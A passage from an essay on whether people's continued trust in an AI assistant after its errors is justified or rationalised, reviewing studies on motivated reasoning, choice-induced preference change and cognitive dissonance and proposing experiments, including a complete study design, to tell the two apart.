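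The evidence is weaker than Thaler's. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and in some other versions of the analysis it narrowly missed significance. When participants had to choose between just "new" and "repeated", good news had no detectable effect. Bolte and Fan also have to assume that people cared about their IQ score. That seems fair, since participants rated its importance at about 7 out of 10.

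The bias also didn't noticeably change what people thought of their own performance. They gave good and bad news almost equal weight, about 0.6 of what Bayes' rule prescribes. Bolte and Fan calculate that a bias of this size about repetition would be too small to detect in people's views of their performance. A motive can therefore distort how someone explains the evidence without much affecting her conclusion. Similarly, a user might accept an excuse for an AI's error too easily and still lower her trust by about the right amount.

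### Learning what to want, before or after

These experiments used artificial messages so that the researchers could calculate what people ought to learn. Little and Nunnari found a way to use ordinary political arguments instead. Their method relies on the fact that a Bayesian who receives a fixed set of information reaches the same final belief whatever order it comes in. If a motive affects which information people accept, it should matter more when they acquire the motive before they receive the information.

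This approach follows Little's later paper, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025). According to Little and Nunnari, its theory is that people are more likely to accept information when they already know it favours their side. If they learn this only later, they can't easily recover what they ignored.

In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot proposals, such as a change to Colorado's voting system. They read a reason for or against each proposal and learned which party's politicians supported it, in random order. Endorsements from their own party affected them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Someone who honestly thinks her party backs better policies should be influenced by its endorsements, even though many observers would call that bias. The endorsements had no more effect when they came before the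 reasons, so the experiment gave no evidence that people were filtering the reasons.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side after reading the information, those who argued for the proposal ended up about 7 points more willing to vote for it than those who argued against it. The gap was nearly 12 points among participants who learned their side before reading. Both groups received the same kinds of information and wrote an argument, so Bayesian updating doesn't explain the extra difference.

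Order can matter for reasons other than motives, since people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always putting the side participants had to argue at the beginning or end. Participants' memories didn't clearly favour information that helped their side, though their opinions drifted towards that side as they read. The design also can't detect a wish that affects only the starting belief, which Little and Nunnari think is almost impossible to detect by any method.

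The contrast between the two experiments suggests that having to argue for something distorts people's judgement more than belonging to a side does. The proud researcher had to persuade her firm to buy the assistant, so she may have been arguing for it before she had seen much of its record.

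## Which experiments could tell justified from rationalised trust?

We can't tell from the proud researcher's reactions to errors how much of her trust comes from wanting the assistant to be good. An experiment can avoid this problem by creating that wish in some participants. Suppose a coin toss decides which participants have to recommend an assistant to other people, and everyone sees the same record of its performance. If the recommenders end up thinking better of the assistant, recommending it must be the cause, because both groups saw the same evidence.

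This comparison detects even a wish that affected trust only before the first error. In the earlier example, such a wish had raised the researcher's confidence in the assistant from 50% to 80%. A group with her evidence but no stake would average about 50% from the start.

Experiments can vary the excuse, as in Test A, or the stake, as in Test B. Researchers have already run parts of such experiments on AI systems. Biswas and colleagues collected forecasts before any errors occurred, and other teams randomly assigned apologies and explanations. The full designs here are proposals, built mostly from methods that psychologists and economists have used on other subjects.

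### Choosing an assistant

The obvious way to give people a stake in an assistant is to let them choose it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two of their experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and a random draw then decided which they got. The AI's support scored higher than a human's only among people who had chosen the AI.

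That could reflect either loyalty to their own choice or knowledge of what would suit them, because the draw decided only people's partners, not their choices. Those who chose the AI already thought it less judgemental than a human and better at giving advice.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, found a similar problem in fifty years of research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual "free-choice" experiment, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Psychologists took this as a sign that people were justifying their choices.

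Suppose a group of lawyers roughly rate two assistants 7 out of 10 each. Half of them actually think the first deserves an 8 and the second a 6, and the other half think the reverse. Each lawyer chooses the assistant she prefers. If they then rate both again, more accurately, the chosen one averages 8 and the rejected one 6. The gap looks like loyalty to the chosen assistant, but the lawyers had the same preferences before they chose.

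To test this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The ratings still drifted towards the items people later chose, and the choice can't have caused that. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the drift was about as large as when people chose after the first rating and before the second. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain that researchers can compare the two orders to look for a real effect of choosing.

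The artefact may not account for everything. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though part of the result can be rescued. They also point out that ratings have shifted in "blind choice" studies, where the artefact shouldn't arise. Still, if a firm let its lawyers pick an assistant and then found that they forgave its mistakes more than a rival's, it would have learned little about pride, because the lawyers who picked it probably already thought better of it.

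Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, randomised people's choices without deceiving them. They offered people a gamble alongside another that was randomly selected to be plainly better or plainly worse, which effectively determined whether people took the first gamble or turned it down. When participants later chose between the first gamble and a new one, they picked the first about equally often whether they had taken it or turned it down before.

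The same method would work with AI assistants. Experimenters could show everyone the records of three assistants, one middling, one clearly better and one clearly worse, then flip a coin to decide which of the other two to offer alongside the middling one. Nearly everyone would choose the one with the better record. But such an easy choice gives people little to be proud of, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence about a researcher who fought for a purchase.

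### Vouching for an assistant

Asking people to vouch for an assistant gives them a stronger stake in it, and researchers can assign each person an assistant at random. Half of the participants might write a recommendation of assistant A and the other half of assistant B, which has the same record. The recommendations go out under the writers' names to people who will use the assistant and then rate the advice. Researchers should tell the writers that the assignment is random, so that nobody takes the request as a sign of the assistant's quality.

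Research on cognitive dissonance shows what can go wrong with such a design. In the standard experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than those who are told to write, because they can't explain their essay by saying they were ordered to write it.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this paradigm in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Most used a proposed rise in tuition fees as the topic. After the task, students rated their support for the proposal from 1 to 9.

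| What students did | How free they felt to refuse (1–9) | Support afterwards (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in favour, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Wrote in favour, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, after the same reminder | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not change their opinions. Writing in favour of the proposal changed their opinions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues took as their model found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

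Writing may have changed the students' views through dissonance, since those who argued against their own views reported more inner conflict than those who wrote about other policies. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more conflict ended up less favourable to the proposal, which fits dissonance theory poorly. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes listing good arguments for the proposal.

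An experiment that compared people who recommended an AI system to others in writing with people who wrote nothing could not separate the effects of pride and self-persuasion. The control group has to write the same kind of recommendation, knowing that nobody will read it. A third group can write about something else, and comparing it with the control group would show the effect of writing a recommendation.

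According to Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defended the role of choice against the replication by arguing that students who were simply told to write still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies found even more perceived freedom in that group, and the researchers still took the results as support for the theory.

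Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who argued against their views changed their minds only if they said they had felt free. But the students weren't assigned to feel free or unfree, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong opinions may both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to persuade. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't test for pride by comparing people who vouched for a system and say they would be embarrassed with those who vouched for it and say they wouldn't.

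Another objection was that a short, unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people are nearly always doing something else beforehand, so an effect that fragile would rarely appear in real life. Similarly, if pride in an assistant faded after ten minutes of other work, it could hardly keep a lawyer loyal to that assistant for months.

The older evidence is also thin. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind and found a median of 13.5 people per group. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. They would have needed 86 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, conclude that the theory may survive but that its methods need work.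 They recommend large, registered studies that measure the discomfort directly and don't depend on choice alone.

The main analysis in Vaidis and colleagues' replication included students who refused to write the essay, because students with the strongest views are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds. Someone who distrusts AI may likewise refuse to recommend an assistant. If researchers dropped such people from the vouching group only, the rest of that group would look loyal even if vouching had no effect.

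### Observers and payment

An experiment could compare each user's judgement of the assistant with that of an observer who watches a recording of the user's session, including the prompts, answers and corrections. If the user thinks better of the assistant than the observer does, her involvement may have distorted her judgement.

A user may also have evidence that the observer lacks. She knows what she meant by a prompt, so she may rightly see that it was ambiguous. Researchers can reduce this difference by supplying the prompts themselves. The comparison is also more informative if only some users vouch for the assistant, because even users without a stake may pay closer attention than observers. Observers can be wrong too, so a gap between users and observers shows that at least one group has misjudged the evidence, but not which.

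Paying people for accurate beliefs helps to separate what they think from what they say for show. Researchers studying AI advice have already tried something different, which is paying for right answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were more likely to override the advice when money was at stake. The money may have made them think harder without lowering their opinion of the AI.

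*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes the difficulty of asking people about their beliefs. Its participants used an AI adviser in a lie-detection experiment. At first, the researchers asked about the adviser's ability only at the end, in case asking earlier affected whether people followed its advice. They also didn't pay for accurate answers, because evidence on whether payment improves such answers is mixed. They then added a second version to address both issues.

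The payment rule in Thaler's experiment shows how weak an incentive can be. Participants who put the chance of something at *a* earned 100 × (1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if it was true and 100 × (1 − *a*²) if it was false. They earned most on average by reporting their real belief, *b*, and the average cost of reporting something else was

100 × (*a* − *b*)² points.

If the legal researcher believes the next answer has an 81.8% chance of being right but reports 90%, she loses about 0.7 points. With Thaler's prizes, that would be less than a cent. An experimenter would have to pay far more to get an honest report from someone with a reputation to protect.

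If people who vouched for an AI system stop reporting extra confidence in it when they are paid well for accuracy, much of that confidence was probably insincere. If they still report it, they probably believe what they say. Trust must be sincere to count as rationalised, so payment should reduce lying about trust much more than it reduces rationalisation.

### Taking away the excuse

In Test A, participants explain an error, learn that their explanation is false, and say what they think now. Suppose the assistant invents a source and a participant blames an ambiguous prompt. Researchers could have asked several independent readers beforehand, without showing them the answer, whether the prompt was clear. If the readers all understood it in the same way, telling the participant this shows her that her explanation is false without deceiving her.

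Someone who offers a new excuse for an AI's error after an earlier one fails is not necessarily rationalising. An honest person who rules out one explanation will also find the others more likely, including those that don't count against the AI. Researchers can measure this shift by asking participants to divide 100 points among the possible causes before and after the earlier excuse fails.

| Who | When | Ambiguous prompt | Unusual topic | Poor assistant |
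|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at first | Before | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Honest user | After | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Rationalising user | After | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The honest user keeps the remaining causes in proportion, so she still thinks an unusual topic is two-thirds as likely as a poor assistant. She has a new excuse, but she also thinks worse of the assistant. The rationalising user gives all the spare points to the new excuse, and her opinion of the assistant doesn't change.

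This measure also works for a colleague who has a long record to go on, whom Test A can wrongly classify as rationalising. Suppose he gives 70 points to the prompt, 25 to the topic and 5 to a poor assistant. If the prompt is ruled out, he should give about 83 to the topic and 17 to a poor assistant. He can pass while keeping a high opinion of the assistant, because the test measures whether he keeps the remaining explanations in proportion, not how far his trust falls.

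The figures assume that learning the prompt was clear doesn't change the relative likelihood of the other causes. Showing that the assistant fails again on a clearer prompt would break this assumption, because a poor assistant is more likely to fail twice. Many people also find it hard to divide points coherently, so researchers should compare the average change among people who vouched with the average change among those who didn't, rather than judge each person's arithmetic.

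### The same excuse for a rival

Researchers can test whether people blame a bad prompt for an error by an assistant they trust, but not for the same error by a rival. Each participant sees both assistants give the same false answer to the same prompt, then rates how far the prompt explains each error. Blaming the prompt more for the trusted assistant's error would be a double standard, which suggests rationalised trust.

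An honest user can have reason to excuse one assistant's error more readily than another's, because an innocent explanation is more likely for an assistant she already has grounds to think reliable. The legal researcher might therefore be right to be more forgiving of an assistant she has used for months than of one she barely knows.

The two assistants should have identical records, and each participant should be randomly assigned one to vouch for. If participants then excuse their own assistant's errors more than the other's, they have no evidence to justify the difference. The order in which they see the errors should also be random, because some people may remember the first one better.

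### News about the assistant's score

Thaler's design could also test trust in an assistant. The user would state her median estimate of how many of 100 answers the assistant got right, then judge whether to believe a message saying the true number is higher or lower than her estimate. An unbiased user should find both messages equally believable, while one who wants the assistant to be good will find "higher" more believable.

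Thaler preferred this to comparing how strongly people react to good and bad news. He lists three studies that found stronger reactions to good news and five that did not, and notes that because people are generally slow to learn, such comparisons can hide the effect of a motive.

A count out of 100 causes a problem, because Thaler's calculation assumes that the true answer never exactly equals the person's estimate. His participants hit the exact answer only 0.7% of the time, and skipped the question about the source when they did. Suppose a user has checked 100 answers, found 90 right, and guesses the score on another hundred. There is nearly a 10% chance that the score will exactly match her median. If it doesn't, she may honestly think that one direction has a 55% chance and the other 45%, because no whole number splits her beliefs evenly. That gap is as large as the effect Thaler found.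 If she guesses a score out of 1,000 instead, the chance of an exact match falls to about 1% and the problem nearly disappears.

Comparing vouchers with other users helps account for the remaining errors in people's medians, as long as both groups make similar errors. One likely difference between the groups would make a motive harder to detect. If vouchers exaggerate their first estimate to look good, they privately expect the real number to be lower and should find "lower" more believable.

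### Committing in advance

Researchers could extend the forecasts that Biswas and colleagues collected to cover excuses as well. Before any error, participants would say what they would believe about the assistant if it invented a source in reply to a clear prompt, and in reply to an ambiguous one. Someone who says she would hold the error against the assistant only if the prompt was clear has set that standard before she has an error to excuse.

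She could still avoid her commitment by deciding afterwards that the prompt was ambiguous, so she has to specify in advance who will judge that, for example the independent readers. If they judge the prompt clear and her belief stays above her forecast, she has broken her own standard.

People forecast their own reactions badly even without a motive to rationalise, so the experiment should again compare people who vouched for the system with people who didn't. Only half of each group should make forecasts, because making one may itself reduce rationalising. If it does, the confidence gap between the two groups should be larger among people who made no forecasts.

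### Where people check

Someone with a stake in trusting an assistant might check its work for reassurance. To test this, researchers could give participants 20 new answers and enough time to check five. Participants who want to catch as many errors as possible should check the five answers they think most likely to be wrong. If they instead check the five they think safest and count those as successes, their record will make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

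There is some reason to expect people to check fairly. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, studied people who learned that an investment was doing badly and could put more money into it. Those responsible for the original investment looked for information much as the others did. But they judged what they found to be more favourable to reinvesting, which partly explained why they put in more money.

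Schultze and colleagues suggest that people facing a loss want to appear fair, and that they can easily look at both sides but struggle to notice bias in how they weigh them. (The people responsible had also picked an investment they liked, so some of the difference may reflect an honestly higher opinion of it, as in the free-choice studies.) Even-handed checking therefore wouldn't show that the proud researcher's trust is justified. Experimenters should also show participants an unclear result, such as a blank search in an incomplete database, and ask what they conclude from it about their own assistant and about the rival.

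Researchers could separate avoiding bad news from saving effort by offering users the result of a check they don't have to run themselves. A user who is merely busy should accept, since it takes her no time, so one who declines may prefer not to know. Thaler considers the evidence that people avoid unwelcome information more consistent than the evidence that they react to it less, so this measure may be one of the more promising.

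### What each explanation predicts

In the designs that vary the stake, only rationalisation predicts a difference between people who vouched for the assistant and people who did not. To separate the other four explanations, researchers also have to vary the length of the assistant's record and check whether people noticed its errors.

| Design | Missed the error | Trusts the record | Expects errors and checks | Relies without a good opinion | Rationalises |
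|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching assigned at random | No effect on belief | No effect on belief | No effect on belief | No effect on belief | Vouchers more confident |
| Users compared with observers | Differ only if one group noticed | Same belief | Same belief | Same low belief | Users with a stake more confident |
| Longer record, same errors | Belief doesn't fall with either record | Belief falls less | Checks with either record | Keeps using it with either record | Length matters less to vouchers |
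| Large payment for accurate beliefs | No change | No change | No change | Belief stays low | Vouchers stay more confident |
| Excuse shown to be false | Had no excuse | Other causes stay in proportion | Other causes stay in proportion | Opinion may fall, use continues | New excuse takes the spare points |
| Same excuse for a rival | Had no excuse | Equal treatment | Equal treatment | Equal treatment | Own assistant treated better |
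| "Higher" or "lower" message | Equally believable | Equally believable | Equally believable | Equally believable | "Higher" more believable |
| Forecast before the error | Belief doesn't fall as forecast | Belief matches forecast | Belief matches forecast | Belief falls as forecast, use doesn't | Belief falls less than forecast |
| Choice of what to check | Checks little, accepts free results | Checks the doubtful answers | Checks nearly everything | Depends on time, accepts free results | May decline free results or excuse bad ones |

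These predictions assume that each person has only one reason for continuing. The results for someone who misses one error and excuses another will fall between two columns. Slow learning can also produce part of the pattern in the last column, because a slow learner's belief falls less than forecast. However, slow learning would not make vouchers differ from people who wrote the same recommendation in private.

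### One complete study

A single study could combine most of these designs. It needs about 1,200 adults and an assistant that names a source for a factual claim. The researchers must already have checked more than a thousand of the assistant's answers. Participants can check each source or use it without checking. They lose 15 points for each check, which always catches a false source, and 100 points for using a false source. Skipping the check therefore makes sense only if they are more than 85% confident that the source is correct.

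The experiment randomly assigns people to six groups of 200. Half the participants see a record of 20 of the assistant's checked answers, 18 of them right, and the other half see 100, with 90 right. Within each half, a third vouch for the assistant, a third write the same kind of recommendation but one that nobody will read, and a third write about another subject. All participants then see the assistant answer ten more questions and get three wrong.

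| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the evidence supports before the errors | 0.864 | 0.892 |
| Belief that it supports afterwards | 0.813 | 0.875 |
| Best policy afterwards | Check | Skip the check |

The figures assume the weak prior described earlier. Real participants will bring their own expectations, but random assignment should spread these evenly across the groups. As with the legal researcher and her colleague, only people with the short record should start checking after the errors.

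The study would run in this order:

1. Participants read the records of the assistant and an equally good rival, and state how likely the assistant's next answer is to be right.
2. They write their texts and state their belief again. Half of each group also forecast how an error would change it.
3. They see the ten new answers with the correct sources alongside, and mark the ones that are wrong.
4. They state their belief a third time, with a large payment for accuracy. This is the main result, and it comes before any questions about excuses because those questions could change it.
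5. They divide 100 points among the causes of one error, learn what the independent readers thought of the prompt, and divide the points again. They also judge the same error by the rival.
6. They state a median for the number right out of 1,000 and judge a message saying "higher" or "lower". Finally, they decide which of 20 new answers to check, and some of them can see the results for free.

The main comparison is between the 400 people who vouch and the 400 who write the same thing in private. If beliefs within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. If the measured difference is zero, the 95% interval will run from about −2 to +2 points, which rules out an effect of 3 points in this setting. A smaller study would have a wider interval, so finding no difference might not rule out that effect.

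The researchers should publish in advance what would count against each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis about people who keep relying on the assistant without good reason to expect better answers | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| They missed the errors | Most of them marked all three wrong answers correctly |
| They trust it because of its record | Belief and checking are the same after a short record as after a long one |
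| They expect errors and check | They skip most checks, before and after the errors |
| They rely on it without a good opinion of it | Their paid beliefs stay above 0.85 |
| Their stake leads them to rationalise | Vouchers are less than 3 points more confident than private writers, with the whole 95% interval below 3, and treat the rival's error and the "higher" message no differently from private writers |

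Some results would fall between these hypotheses. For example, vouchers and private writers might be equally confident, and both more confident than people who wrote about something else, which would repeat the pattern Vaidis and colleagues found. The writers' extra confidence would be unjustified, because a coin toss chose which side they argued, but it might not come from motivated reasoning. They might have collected reasons on one side and given them too much weight.

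If vouchers are more confident, their answers about excuses will help explain why. Vouchers who accept weak excuses for their own assistant but reject the same excuses for the rival are doing what Dana did. Vouchers who are more confident but treat both assistants' errors alike may have raised their opinion before any error and reasoned fairly from there. Their second statement of belief, made after the writing but before the errors, would show whether their opinion had already risen.

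The study would still not identify individual rationalisers. Suppose 30% of vouchers excuse their own assistant while rejecting the same excuse for the rival, and 20% of private writers do the same. If vouching never makes anyone fairer, a third of the vouchers with this double standard have it because they vouched. The other two thirds would have had it anyway, and nobody could tell from the results who belongs to which group.

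People who vouch for an assistant to strangers for an hour also have much less at stake than people who persuade their own firm to spend money on one. A field trial could come closer to the second situation. A firm introducing an assistant could ask lawyers to volunteer as its named sponsors, choose sponsors from the volunteers by lot, and send all the volunteers the same monthly accuracy report. The sponsors and the other volunteers would have started with similar opinions, but only the sponsors would have their names on the purchase. Few firms have hundreds of willing sponsors, so several would have to run the trial together.
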